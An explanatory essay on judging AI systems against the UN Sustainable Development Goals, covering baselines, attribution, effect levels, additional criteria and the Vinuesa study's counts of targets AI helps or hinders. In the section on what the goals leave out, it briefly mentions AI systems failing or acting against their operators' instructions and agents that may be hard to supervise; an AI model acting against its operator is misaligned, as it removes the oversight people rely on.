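# Assessing AI systems against the Sustainable Development Goals

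## What the goals are and why they are used to judge AI

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims for 2030, including ending poverty, reducing inequality and acting against climate change. The member states of the United Nations adopted them in September 2015 as the core of the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. Researchers have since used the goals as a checklist for judging how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people, economies and the environment. They identify which goals an AI system affects and whether it helps or hinders progress on each.

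AI is a loose term. Sætra (2021), in *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals*, argues for using the goals to judge AI and borrows a broad definition of it as any software that can do at least one of several tasks, such as recognising a face, forecasting the weather, supporting a medical diagnosis or holding a conversation. This includes both chatbots and programs that estimate tomorrow's demand for water.

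### The 2030 Agenda

The Agenda is a UN General Assembly resolution, *Transforming our world* (2015), which passed without a vote. Its goals replaced the eight Millennium Development Goals, which ran from 2000 to 2015, and are much broader in scope. Governments declared in the resolution that the new goals apply to developed and developing countries alike and are "integrated and indivisible", so no country should pursue only some of them.

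Each goal is broad and is divided into more specific aims called targets, 169 in all. Most targets end in a number, such as 13.1, and describe a result. Those that end in a letter, such as 13.a, mostly concern the money, skills and institutions needed to achieve results.

Countries measure progress toward the targets with statistics called indicators. The United Nations' *SDG Indicators* page lists 251 of them, but thirteen appear under two or three targets each, which leaves 234 different ones. Statisticians revise the list every year, so older publications give other totals. The United Nations counted 232 in 2019 and 231 in 2024.

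Goal 13, on climate change, shows how the levels fit together. It has five targets:

| Target | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| 13.1 | Make all countries more resilient to climate hazards and natural disasters |
| 13.2 | Build climate measures into national policy and planning |
| 13.3 | Improve education, awareness and institutional capacity on climate change, including early warning |
| 13.a | Developed countries to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries, and to get the Green Climate Fund fully running |
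| 13.b | Raise the capacity for climate planning in the least developed countries and small island states |

The United Nations indicators for target 13.1 include the number of people killed, missing or directly affected by disasters per 100,000 population, and the number of countries with a national strategy for reducing disaster risk. An AI flood-warning system could plausibly change the first figure, but only governments can change the second. None of the five targets in the table sets an amount by which emissions must fall, so an assessor who wants to count a data centre's emissions against Goal 13 has to argue from the goal's heading.

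### Progress by 2026

*The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (United Nations, 2026) is the official yearly account of progress towards the goals. A trend could be computed for 139 of the 169 targets. Of these, 15 per cent are on track or already met, 21 per cent show moderate progress, 32 per cent are advancing only marginally, 17 per cent have stalled, and 15 per cent have fallen below their 2015 level.

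Progress on Goal 13 is mixed, even within a single indicator. Deaths from disasters fell from 2.11 per 100,000 people a year in 2005–2014 to 0.75 in 2015–2024, while the rate of people affected roughly doubled, from 1,199 to 2,445. Global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record in 2024.

Some goals also have less data than the headline percentages suggest. Fewer than a third of the indicators for gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice have enough data to show a trend, so someone assessing an AI system against one of these goals may find no national trend to compare the system's effect with.

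### Pursuing the goals with AI, and judging AI by them

In his foreword to the 2026 report, the UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for governments to harness AI for development. Many researchers are applying AI to development on a small scale. Gohr, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in sustainable development research*, reviewed 792 articles that apply AI to one or more of the goals. Of the 291 uses whose role they could classify, 91 were for forecasting and 76 were for tuning complex systems such as energy grids. They found no empirical study that applied AI to Goal 1, on poverty, and very few articles that combined advanced AI methods with real expertise in sustainability.

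Using AI to pursue the goals is different from judging AI by them, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other. For example, a study might show that a model predicts a river's flow more accurately than older methods did. To judge the model by the goals, an assessor also needs to know whether a water authority acted on the forecast, who received water as a result, how much electricity the model used, and what the authority would have done without the AI system, which is called the baseline.

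Sætra adds another reason for caution, which is that a model shown to help with a goal can often hinder it too. Methods that detect money laundering can help launderers avoid detection, and a system that tracks fish stocks for conservation can guide a fleet that is overfishing them. The effect depends on who uses the model and under what rules, which a laboratory demonstration does not test.

### The sociotechnical system

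A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, infrastructure and rules that shape its effects. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Save the SDGs on Its Own* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala points out, for example, that AI now often predicts demand for water better than traditional methods, which helps utilities cut waste and cope with drought. But a utility can also use these predictions to ration supply in ways that deepen existing inequality. The effect depends on who sets the thresholds, who audits the outcome and whether households can challenge a decision, all of which lie outside the model. Two cities could therefore buy identical software and end up with opposite results on Goal 10, which concerns inequality.

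Sætra defines the system much more broadly, to include the economy in which companies build AI. A handful of countries and firms control the very large data sets and computing power that modern AI depends on. AI-driven farm machinery may raise output in rich countries while widening the gap between their farmers and those in poor countries. An assessor who looked only at the farms with the machines would record the higher output but miss the widening gap.

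Sætra acknowledges that the wider view has to rest partly on theory, because nobody can find empirical evidence for every indirect, long-run consequence of a technology. Theory is easier than evidence to fit to a preferred conclusion. Sætra presents the framework as tentative and leaves the exact make-up of the surrounding system open, which seems appropriately cautious. The claim that AI as a whole concentrates wealth needs much more support than the claim that software has no fixed effect of its own, which the water example shows without any theory of capitalism.

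### Several aims, no exchange rate

A multi-criteria assessment judges one thing against several aims, measured in different units, with no agreed rate for converting between them.

Suppose a water utility's forecasting system saves 200 million litres of water a year, adds 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide through the electricity it uses, and leads the utility to restrict supply to 400 more poor households in dry months. The water saved is relevant to Goal 6 (water), the emissions to Goal 13 (climate), and the restrictions to Goals 6 and 10 (inequality). Each figure is clear on its own, but whether the system is good overall depends on how many litres would make up for restricting one household's supply, or whether any number would, and no organisation has settled that.

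The UN's 2026 report describes all goals and targets as equally important, so an assessment cannot ignore any of them. But the report gives no way to compare a large effect on one target with a small effect on another, especially when the effects are measured in different units, such as litres and households.

Assessors can easily judge a system that does better than its baseline on every criterion, or worse on every one, because they don't have to weigh gains on some criteria against losses on others. Mixed results are harder to judge, and assessors should expect them with 17 goals.

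### Three things an assessor might be judging

People speak of "the impact of AI on the goals" when they have quite different objects in mind.

The broadest level of analysis covers AI as a whole, as a general technology used around the world. The baseline is a world without AI, which nobody can observe, and the evidence comes from many studies of particular uses. Sætra works mainly at this level, as does much of the academic debate.

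A deployment is narrower. It is one AI system used in a particular place for a particular purpose, such as a water utility's forecasting system. The assessor can ask what the utility did before it had the system, collect local figures and talk to the people it affects. Most of the practical decisions that an assessment can inform, such as whether to buy, change or switch off a system, are about deployments.

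An assessment can also cover a company's whole AI activity, meaning everything it builds, sells and runs, along with the data centres behind it. An investor or a regulator may care most about this. It includes more than the individual deployments, because the company uses some resources, such as electricity for training a model, before any customer has used the product. Its customers may also have opposing aims. Sætra remarks that AI helps extract oil and gas as much as it helps plan wind farms, and one supplier could easily sell to both.

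Assessors make mistakes when they apply a conclusion about one thing, such as a single AI system, to another, such as its maker or AI as a whole. A successful leak detector in one city does not show that its maker is a net contributor to Goal 6, much less that AI is good for water. Sætra calls that last inference shallow, since someone else can usually find an isolated case that points the other way. Similarly, a finding that AI worsens inequality worldwide is no evidence that a clinic in one district should turn off its diagnostic software.

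### The case for the goals, and the first doubts

One argument for judging AI against the goals is that the usual standards measure other things. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) finds that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on risk and on properties of the system itself, such as whether it is secure or explainable. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four classes of risk but, on Fourie's reading, has no mechanism for assessing benefits to society alongside the risks. Fourie also cites a study comparing 43 national AI strategies with international AI indices. The study found social impact under-represented in the indices and called for measures of AI's effect in the areas the goals cover. This is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the goals are the best way to fill it. Fourie's own framework starts from human freedom instead.

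The goals have a standing that a list drawn up by an AI company or a university department would lack. All 193 UN member states adopted them, after more than two years of consultation that included a survey with over seven million responses. An assessor who starts from them is less open to the charge of inventing criteria to get the answer they wanted. However, the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026) reports that a few states, most notably the United States, now actively oppose the framework, though most remain committed.

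The goals are also useful because they range from hunger to courts to oceans. This breadth makes it harder to praise an AI system for its effect on economic growth while overlooking its effect on water. The goals still omit some concerns, including privacy.

The goals are also already in use. In IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a team from the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators, which developed the indicator list, describes them as a shared language that national and international bodies have built into their work. Target 12.6 encourages companies to put sustainability information into their regular reports, and the number of companies that publish such reports has more than quadrupled since 2015. (That figure covers sustainability reports in general. It shows a habit of reporting, and says little about how many companies use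 the goals or use them well.)

The first doubt about using the goals to judge AI is that governments wrote them for governments. The Agenda has "each government setting its own national targets" guided by the global ones, and gives governments the main responsibility for reviewing progress. Most of the indicators describe a whole country, and some count countries. A single chatbot or crop-monitoring tool will rarely change a national statistic detectably, so the assessor has to translate the target into something one system could affect, and two competent people may translate it differently.

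Vague wording also makes the targets hard to assess against. Politicians negotiated them, and statisticians then had to find ways of measuring them. The IAEG-SDGs team, drawing on earlier research, estimates that only about 30 per cent of the targets state an explicit quantity to reach. For the rest, an assessor can often tell which direction counts as progress but not how much would be enough.

Sætra raises a different worry, that the goals tend to be optimistic about technology. Many of them assume that technology will solve problems it helped to cause. Assessments based on the goals may therefore judge a new technology too favourably.

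A final doubt is that the goals expire in 2030, and discussion of a successor has begun. The IAEG-SDGs team advises governments to simplify and strengthen the present framework rather than start afresh, though governments may not take the advice. A target can still be useful as a criterion after its deadline is missed. Target 13.a set 2020 as the year for $100 billion in climate finance, and donors first passed that sum in 2022. Target 14.5 called for the protection of a tenth of coastal and marine areas by 2020, and the world reached that level in April 2026. The supply of data is less secure, because it depends on statistical offices whose funding is already shrinking. A data centre that opens in 2026 will probably outlast the goals, and an assessment of it will be easier to carry over to their successor if the assessment states each target in words as well as by number.

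## Setting the boundary and choosing the criteria

Before scoring anything, an assessor has to decide what to judge, what to compare it with, which effects to count, and which criteria to use. These choices can determine the result in advance. For example, an assessor who counts only the litres saved by the water utility's forecasting system will never score the restrictions on poor households.

### The model, the product and the setting

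"The AI system" can mean the model, the product or the deployment. The model is the trained program that turns data into a forecast or an answer. The product is what a customer buys, usually one or more models with an interface, data connections and terms of use. The deployment is the product in its setting, including the staff who act on its output, the rules they follow and the people they affect.

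Rohde, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI*, drew up criteria for AI systems that focus on how organisations build and run them. They also had to include how a system is used, because some effects, such as those on jobs, depend on the application. The deployment is usually the right thing to assess against the goals.

*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) sets out a way to audit both an AI project's technology and its setting. Auditors hold at least four interviews, with 218 questions in total. An organisational lead answers questions about the project's purpose, governance and social effects, and a technical lead answers questions about the model, the data and the energy they use. Auditors also talk to users and to the people the system affects, but only if the case seems to need it. This weakens the method for judging inequality, since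 a project's managers may not know which households got less than they needed. The team tried the method on one project at their own institute before publishing it, so how well it works elsewhere is uncertain.

### Which stages and side effects count

A system has effects before anyone uses it and after everyone has stopped. Laurent, Owsianiak and colleagues (2020), in *UN SDG Assessment Methodology and Guideline*, wrote a Danish guideline for judging research projects against the goals, and they divide a product's life cycle into stages that suit physical goods. Frameworks written for AI follow the software instead:

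| Framework | Stages of the life cycle |
|---|---|
| Laurent and colleagues | Raw materials; production; use; recycling and end of life |
| Rohde and colleagues | Organisational embedding; conceptualisation; data management; model development; implementation; use and decision-making |
| Züger and colleagues | Planning and design; data; model; deployment and use |

An assessor who followed only the software could miss the mines that supply metals for chips and the waste from old servers. Rohde and colleagues cover these with a separate criterion on hardware, and Züger and colleagues ask what will happen to the equipment after the project ends. A life cycle for physical goods, however, has no obvious place for the work of preparing data. AlgorithmWatch's *SustAIn*, the web page of a German project on sustainable AI, describes "click workers" who sort training data under very poor conditions.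 Their treatment is relevant to Goal 8, which includes decent work, and an assessor will find it only by looking at the data stage.

If a supplier trains one model and sells it to a thousand utilities, an assessor of one utility has to decide how much of the training electricity to count. The assessor could reasonably count a share in proportion to the utility's use of the model, or leave the training to an assessment of the supplier. But if assessors choose differently, their figures won't be comparable.

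The boundary must also include effects on things the project was not meant to change. Laurent and colleagues start from the whole world and narrow it to the activities the project could alter, keeping doubtful ones until there is reason to think they will not change. One of their examples is a new plant-based fuel for cars. A boundary around cars and filling stations shows that less petrol is burned. A wider one also includes the farmland needed for the crops, the natural land that farmers may clear as a result, and the drivers who may travel more because their cars seem clean. For the water utility, a wider boundary would include households that buy water from tankers when the utility restricts their supply.

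Laurent and colleagues look ahead to 2030 by default, to match the Agenda and avoid very uncertain forecasts, though they ask assessors to note important later effects. That gave them ten years in 2020, but it leaves only four for a system that goes live at the end of 2026. Fourie points out that heavy use of AI could raise productivity at first but leave people less skilled in the medium to long term. The system's expected working life would be a better minimum horizon.

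### The baseline

Laurent and colleagues use as their baseline the world as it would have developed without the project, because comparing a system's first year with the year before is misleading if other things changed too.

Suppose the utility lost 200 million litres less water in the system's first year than the year before. If it was also replacing old pipes, and the new pipes alone would have saved 120 million litres, the system saved only 80 million. The same correction applies to harms. If the utility restricted supply to an additional 400 poor households, but would have restricted 300 of them anyway under its old drought rules, the system accounts for the other 100.

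An assessor can consider several possible uses of a project, but Laurent and colleagues stress that the assessor must compare them all with the same baseline. Otherwise, a weak version of a system could look better than a strong one only because it was compared with something worse.

Sometimes a new technology does more than replace an old one. Laurent and colleagues give the example of smartphones, which displaced older mobile phones but did not reduce the use of computers. Smartphones also created a new need, to be online all the time, which helped social media grow. An assessor who treated the smartphone as a better telephone would have missed most of its effects on society. Chatbots are hard to assess for the same reason. Some people use one in place of a search engine, while others use one for things they would not otherwise have done. These two uses need different baselines in practice,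 even though both are compared with a world without the chatbot.

### When an effect is due to AI

AI projects often bring other changes with them, such as new water meters or extra staff. If the baseline removes the whole project, the assessor credits AI with the effects of all these changes. Under Sætra's stricter rule, AI helps or hinders a goal only where it is "a main factor" in the result. If a device could easily do the same job without AI, AI is not the cause of the benefit. Sætra applies this rule to mobile banking in developing countries, an example from an earlier discussion of AI and Goal 8. Phones and ordinary software made mobile banking possible. Much of the technology in "smart cities" is also digital but not AI.

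The rule guards against inflated claims, but Sætra does not say how large a share makes a factor a main one. The rule also gives only a yes or no answer. An assessor who needs an amount can make a second comparison, between the project and a simpler alternative without AI. Suppose the new meters and a simple spreadsheet forecast would have saved 60 million of the project's 80 million litres. AI then adds 20 million. A utility choosing between AI and a spreadsheet needs the 20 million figure, while a regulator deciding whether to continue the whole project needs the full 80 million.

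Züger and colleagues ask project owners to explain why they used AI, and they look for a public argument that it works better than the alternatives. An owner without such an argument will struggle to show that AI was a main factor in any benefit.

Assessors should apply the same test to harms. Crediting AI with the water saved but blaming the managers for the restrictions would be inconsistent, because both follow from the same forecasts. If a spreadsheet would also have left households without water, AI fails the test as a cause of that harm, but the harm still matters to any decision about the project.

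### Micro, meso and macro effects

Effects also differ in whom they reach. Sætra sorts them into a micro level (individuals), a meso level (groups, firms or regions) and a macro level (whole societies or the world). Consider a system that makes warehouse workers more efficient by setting their pace and monitoring whether they keep to it:

| Level | Likely effect | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Workers face more surveillance and have less control over their work | Harms Goal 8 (decent work) |
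| Meso | The firm becomes more productive and profitable | Helps Goal 8 (economic growth) |
| Macro | The gains go mainly to the owners of the firm and the software, which widens inequality | Harms Goal 10 |

The system both helps and harms Goal 8, so a single score would conceal the conflict between the firm and its workers. Sætra therefore treats growth and decent work as separate aims, and splits Goal 9 into innovation, infrastructure and industry. Considering each level also helps an assessor notice whose interests are missing. The gain at the meso level will appear in any assessment because a firm already measures its output, but the assessor has to look for the other two effects.

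Sætra thinks AI tutors could bring affordable teaching to remote places. But if companies build them mainly for the languages and subjects of their profitable home markets, pupils in those markets will benefit while the gap between countries grows. A trial in one school could measure how much its pupils benefit, but not the gap between countries.

### Sætra's five groups of goals

Sætra also distinguishes direct effects, which act on a goal itself, from indirect effects, which reach it through another goal. For example, AI might raise economic growth (Goal 8) in a way that then increases inequality (Goal 10). Using this distinction, the size of AI's effect on each goal and how far that effect spreads to others, Sætra sorts the 17 goals into five groups:

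| Goals | AI's effect, in Sætra's judgement |
|---|---|
| 8 (work and growth), 9 (industry, innovation and infrastructure) | Large, and spreads widely to other goals |
| 3 (health), 4 (education), 11 (cities), 16 (peace and justice) | Direct, and spreads to other goals |
| 5 (gender equality), 10 (inequality), 13 (climate) | Direct, with further effects arriving through other goals; spreads less |
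| 1 (poverty), 2 (hunger), 12 (consumption and production) | Large but mainly indirect; spreads little |
| 6 (water), 7 (energy), 14 (oceans), 15 (life on land), 17 (partnerships) | Little or no direct effect, and limited indirect effect |

The grouping is one scholar's judgement, from early 2021, about AI as a whole. Sætra says that AI affects all the goals to some degree, both directly and indirectly, and that being in the last group does not make a goal unimportant. The table is a poor shortlist for a particular deployment because a goal in the last group may matter most there, as Goal 6 does for a water utility. An assessment of a data centre should also cover Goals 6 and 7, since, as Züger and colleagues note, researchers have now studied how much water and power AI uses.

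### Can one deployment have a macro effect?

Including the macro level when assessing a single deployment may seem pointless, because nobody can trace a change in a country's inequality to one warehouse. Züger and colleagues share some of this doubt. They argue that AI's worldwide resource use can hardly be weighed against its worldwide environmental benefits, and that assessors should work case by case. Rohde and colleagues separate what an organisation can control from what only public policy can change, and they leave the policy matters out of their questionnaire for organisations.

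But if every assessor ignored macro effects, nobody would count them. Ten thousand warehouses could each have an effect too small to detect and together have a large one. This isn't a problem for carbon dioxide, because emissions can be added up. A data centre's 30 tonnes are a known part of the global total, even though their effect on temperature is too small to measure. Inequality has no comparable unit that an assessor could assign to each firm.

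Laurent and colleagues offer a partial solution. They ask the assessor to judge a project at its own scale and then discuss how the result would change if the technology spread to a whole region or the world. For the warehouse system, this means asking what would happen to wages and working conditions if most warehouses adopted it. The answer will be speculative and will describe the technology better than it describes any one firm's decision to use it.

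The economic criteria of Rohde and colleagues are more practical, because they turn a worry about market power into questions about one system. Can other organisations access its code and data? Can customers combine it with a rival's product? Is it less accurate for small or marginal firms than for large ones? The answers do not measure inequality, but an assessor can find them and the system's owner can act on them.

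### Goals, targets or indicators

The assessor next has to choose how specific the criteria should be. Sætra works mainly with the 17 goals, partly because he distrusts counts of targets. Using the goals lets an assessor include effects that no target mentions, such as a data centre's emissions under Goal 13. But the goals are so broad that almost any product can seem to contribute to them. The maker of a fitness app, for example, can easily connect it to "good health and well-being".

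Targets make such claims harder to defend. The fitness app would have to contribute to a target such as 3.4, which is to reduce early deaths from non-communicable diseases. Sætra shows why this detail matters for Goal 9, which covers innovation. Its targets include support for technology development within developing countries (9.b) and wider access to information and communications technology (9.c). A new product from a large American or Chinese company may do nothing for either target, and may widen the gap with poorer countries. An assessor should therefore read the targets before claiming a benefit, then return to the goal's heading to check for harms that the targets leave out.

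Indicators are more specific still, but one deployment rarely has a visible effect on national statistics. Suppose a flood-warning system saves 20 lives a year in a country of 50 million people. If the country's disaster death rate would otherwise match the recent world average of 0.75 per 100,000 a year, it would have 375 such deaths a year without the system, and the system would lower the rate to 0.71. One bad storm could change the rate by more than that. An assessor who relied on the national indicator would probably conclude, wrongly, that the system had no effect.

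The assessor can instead apply the indicator's definition to the area that the system serves, and count deaths per 100,000 people in the river basin. This makes the effect visible, but it can make a small effect look enormous. Laurent and colleagues give the example of a serum that greatly reduces deaths from snake bites. It has a large effect on Goal 3 within the project's own scope, but the deaths it prevents are a small share of all deaths worldwide. The assessor should therefore give both the local result and the size of the population it covers.

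### Screening all the goals, or only the most relevant

Few organisations have the time to study 17 goals and 169 targets in depth. Many therefore use a materiality analysis, a method from corporate reporting for choosing the most relevant topics. The organisation asks which topics its stakeholders care about most, and which ones it affects most and can change, then examines only those that rank highly. Altiorem's *Integrating ESG and AI* describes a framework, informed by insights from 28 companies, that investors can use to do this analysis for each use case. This is sensible because software that reads X-rays raises different problems from software that approves loans.

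Screening can remove harms before anyone has scored them, most likely because of which stakeholders were consulted. If the water utility consults its board, its lenders and its largest customers, they will probably name water, infrastructure and climate. Inequality will rank low, because nobody has asked the households whose supply the utility restricts. The final report could be accurate on every goal it covers and still omit the main objection to the system.

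Narrow definitions can have the same effect. *Toward Responsible AI Use* (Thelisson, Mika and colleagues, 2023) builds an index of companies' use of AI from the goals' targets and indicators, with priority for energy, water, governance, and employees' health and well-being. Goal 3 is about healthy lives for everyone, but the index's health category covers only the company's own staff, and education means training within the company. The paper discusses voice-cloning scams and sexual images made without consent, which can traumatise their victims, yet none of the index's nine categories concerns the well-being of people outside the company. A firm whose product generated such images could still do well on health by looking after its employees.

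Laurent and colleagues work in the opposite order, telling assessors to include every goal that a project might affect, for better or worse, and to remove one only after finding its effect negligible. They also accept that nobody can yet quantify effects across all 17 goals. A quick, qualitative look at every goal, followed by a closer study of a few, is therefore the safer method. It takes longer than a materiality analysis, though the first look should not take very long for one deployment. For each goal left out, the assessor should also give a better reason than that stakeholders did not raise it, such as evidence that the effect is negligible.

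### What the goals leave out

Even an assessor who keeps all 17 goals will miss some of the harms AI can do. Sætra finds that the goals poorly cover harms to individuals that don't depend on who they are or where they live. For example, if facial recognition makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, an assessor can count that against Goal 10. But if it works equally well on everyone, the goals offer little ground for complaint, even though it may invade the privacy of every person it scans. Automated decisions can similarly reduce people's autonomy without treating any group worse than another.

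Target 16.10 calls for the protection of fundamental freedoms, and its indicators cover attacks on journalists, trade unionists and human rights advocates, and laws on access to information. An assessor who used these indicators to measure privacy would miss a company that collected too much data about its customers.

The goals also omit the risk of accidents and loss of control. If a self-driving bus kills a pedestrian, the death counts against target 3.6, on road deaths, but no target covers the risk that an AI system will fail, be misused or act against its operator's instructions. A dangerous system that has not yet hurt anyone could therefore pass an assessment based only on the goals. Fourie includes safety and security under Goal 16, but that goal's targets cover matters such as violence, corruption and access to justice.

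Thelisson and colleagues identify a different gap: the goals do not set physical limits for the environment. They add the planetary boundaries, nine limits that scientists have proposed for processes that keep the Earth stable, such as the climate. These boundaries help an assessor see which kinds of environmental damage are already critical, but they do not show how much of the remaining room one AI system may use.

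### Criteria from outside the goals

The list by Rohde and colleagues, which a journal published in 2024, is one of the fullest sets of additional criteria. It has 19 criteria and 67 measures for checking them:

| Dimension | Criteria | Example of something to check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Defined responsibilities; code of conduct; stakeholder participation; documentation; risk management; complaint mechanism | Can people report errors or invasions of privacy to the operator? |
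| Social | Transparency and accountability; non-discrimination and fairness; technical reliability and human supervision; self-determination and data protection; inclusive and participatory design; cultural sensitivity | Can a person step in and control the system? |
| Ecological | Energy consumption; greenhouse gas emissions; potential for sustainability in use; resources used by hardware | How much of the hardware does the organisation recycle? |
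| Economic | Market diversity and use of innovation potential; distribution effects in target markets; working conditions and jobs | Do workers at every stage of the life cycle receive fair wages? |

Thirteen of these criteria come from the SustAIn project, and AlgorithmWatch's *Assessing the Sustainability of AI* (2022) explains them in plain language. The six governance criteria were added later. For self-determination and data protection, an assessor checks whether users control their own data and whether the product avoids designs that encourage addiction. These checks cover much of what the goals miss on privacy and autonomy. Human supervision and risk management cover part of what the goals miss on accidents.

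Most of the 67 measures describe what an organisation does and give little information about how that affects people. A company can have a code of conduct, a risk assessment and a contact person for ethical questions, and still run a harmful system. Züger and colleagues chose interviews partly because they wanted to go beyond yes-or-no questions. Good practice is still worth recording, especially for risks that have not yet led to harm, but it should not replace evidence of effects.

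The list is also becoming dated. Rohde and colleagues based it on 112 academic publications from 2019 to 2021 and eight existing assessment tools, and they concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. That was before chatbots came into wide use, and well before companies began to let AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves. "Opportunity for human control" is a reasonable criterion for a program that sorts loan applications, but for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, an assessor would also need to know whether anyone can supervise it in practice. The team tested the measures with four organisations that develop AI but agreed not to publish the data, so outsiders cannot see how well the measures worked.

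Sætra recommends human rights as a complement to the goals. Rights belong to each person, so an assessor who uses them asks whether the system wrongs anyone, even if most people benefit. In the water utility example, the assessor would still have to check whether each restricted household has enough to drink, even if supply improved for the city as a whole. For facial recognition, the assessor can consider privacy directly, without first finding discrimination.

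Other assessment schemes deal more directly with safety. Züger and colleagues point to UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, whose principles include safety, privacy and human oversight, and to ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessments. The standard includes misuse and unintended uses among the things to consider, but does not supply the questions to ask. An assessor can use these schemes alongside the goals and report the results separately, because the risk of an accident would be harder to find if it were placed under Goal 3 or Goal 16.

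Fourie's 2025 deliberative framework relies less on a fixed list and more on a procedure for governments deciding how to respond to an AI system. Policymakers and representatives of the other groups first set the limits and rules of the discussion. A wider group then debates the system's effects on society. It includes the system's developers, experts they do not employ, interpreters who can explain technical points, and people who answer an open invitation because they consider themselves affected. The invitation makes it less likely that an organisation will consult only the stakeholders it already knows. The policymakers and representatives then decide and publish their reasons, along with any remaining disagreements.

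The participants consider two kinds of freedom. Freedom as capability is what people and organisations are able to do, and Fourie suggests starting from goals such as health, education and water. Freedom as opportunity is what their surroundings allow, and the suggested starting points include work, inequality and the environment. The participants judge each subject in words, from "clearly constrains" through "mixed" to "clearly enables", and record the arguments behind each judgement. Because they also decide what freedom means for the system in question, they can raise a loss of privacy or choice even though no goal mentions it. Fourie leaves accidents mainly to the risk assessments that governments already use, and wants officials to read those alongside this assessment.

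Fourie's starting points cover four of the 2030 Agenda's five pillars, which are people, planet, prosperity and peace. The fifth, partnership, consists of Goal 17, which Fourie leaves out because it mainly concerns trade, aid, finance and technology transfer between countries. That is reasonable for a government considering effects at home, but Sætra regards the control of AI by a few powerful countries as a serious obstacle to the goals, and technology transfer is one of the remedies. Fourie also leaves Goal 12, on consumption and production, off both lists without explanation, although it belongs to the planet pillar. Participants who followed the lists closely could overlook electronic waste, though they are free to add it because Fourie offers the lists as a minimum.

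Fourie expects the procedure to take a lot of time. It would be better suited to a government deciding whether to allow a system nationwide than to a clinic choosing between two programs.

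## Counting the targets that AI helps and hinders

The most cited figures on AI and the goals are that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets and hinder 59. They come from *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), an article in *Nature Communications*. Teachers now use them too, for example in the University of Oxford's *AI and the Sustainable Development Goals*. The figures cover AI as a whole. They count the targets for which the researchers found at least one source linking AI to progress or harm, and do not measure the size of any effect.

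### How the authors reached the figures

The experts were the ten authors, who came from engineering, the natural sciences and the social sciences. *Using the Sustainable Development Goals to understand and guide AI* explains that they matched topics to expertise and recruited people through their own networks.

The study used a "consensus-based expert elicitation process", a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. One or more authors searched the literature on a goal and decided which of its targets AI could help or hinder. For some goals, other authors then added to the analysis. A reviewer who had not yet taken part criticised the result. Where possible, this reviewer had a different background. The group then discussed the result until they agreed.

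An earlier draft with the same title (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2019) includes a table of who worked on each goal at that stage. For eight of the 17 goals, one author did the whole first analysis and one other reviewed it, so the consensus was between two people. The lead author, who worked in a mechanics department, was a main contributor on six goals, including poverty, education and inequality.

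"The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals" accepted four kinds of evidence: published work on real-world uses, published laboratory studies, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial products. It excluded media reports, educated guesses and real-world uses without peer-reviewed research. One study was enough to link AI to a target, although nearly all targets had several.

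The study requires little evidence to link AI to a target. For target 14.1, on reducing marine pollution, it cites a 2006 paper on software that identifies likely oil spills in satellite images. Under the study's rule, the software counts as a possible help with the target even if no coastguard has used it to stop a spill.

The results for the three groups into which the authors sorted the goals were:

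| Group | Goals | Targets | AI could help | AI could hinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1–7, 11, 16 | 82 | 67 (82%) | 31 (38%) |
| Economy | 8, 9, 10, 12, 17 | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 (33%) |
| Environment | 13, 14, 15 | 27 | 25 (93%) | 8 (30%) |
| All | 1–17 | 169 | 134 (79%) | 59 (35%) |

The 134 targets that AI helps and the 59 that it hinders add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must be in both groups. One is target 1.1, on extreme poverty. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it may also raise the qualifications that jobs require and so shut poor people out of work. Subtracting 59 from 134 therefore does not give the number of targets that AI helps on balance.

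In their 2019 draft, Vinuesa and colleagues counted 128 targets that AI could help and 58 that it could hinder. Most of the later additions were benefits in the economy group. The totals depend on which links the team found. They say that their search was not exhaustive and that a target for which they found no link may still have one.

### The second count

A laboratory demonstration and a large field study count equally in the first total. Vinuesa and colleagues therefore made a second count, in which they gave each source a weight:

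| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| A: sophisticated tools and data on the particular issue, with results that could apply more widely | 1 |
| B: data on the particular issue, but results that apply less widely | 0.75 |
| C: anecdotal, qualitative work | 0.5 |
| D: purely theoretical or speculative work | 0.25 |

Each target received one score for benefit and one for harm, each equal to the weight of the best source describing that effect. For example, if one type B source described a benefit, and sources of types A and D described harms, the target scored 0.75 for benefit and 1 for harm.

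The share for benefits fell from 79 to 71 per cent, and the share for harms from 35 to 23 per cent. Dividing each later share by the earlier one gives the average weight of the best evidence, which is about 0.9 for benefits and 0.66 for harms. The largest fall, 18 percentage points, was for harms to the environment. The paper reported some signs of these harms but no strong evidence for any of the environmental targets.

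These percentages are easy to misread as shares of targets. Sætra, for example, writes that the study found 70 per cent of the targets under Goal 10 "potentially impacted" negatively and 55 per cent "actually impacted". Goal 10 has ten targets, so 55 per cent of them would be five and a half. The 55 per cent figure makes sense if seven targets had weights that added up to 5.5.

The weights also measure the quality of the evidence, not the seriousness of the effect. A grave harm supported only by theory counts a quarter as much as a minor benefit that someone has measured well. The unweighted count has 2.3 benefits for every harm, while the weighted count has about 3.1, partly because researchers have studied AI's harms less thoroughly.

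### The weights hidden in a count

An unweighted count gives every target the same share of the total, 1/169, so a goal's influence depends on how many targets it has. Goal 17, on partnerships, has 19 targets and makes up 11.2 per cent of the total, while Goal 13, on climate, has five and makes up 3 per cent. Partnerships therefore count almost four times as much as climate, although the UN calls all the goals equally important. If every goal counted equally, each would make up 5.9 per cent.

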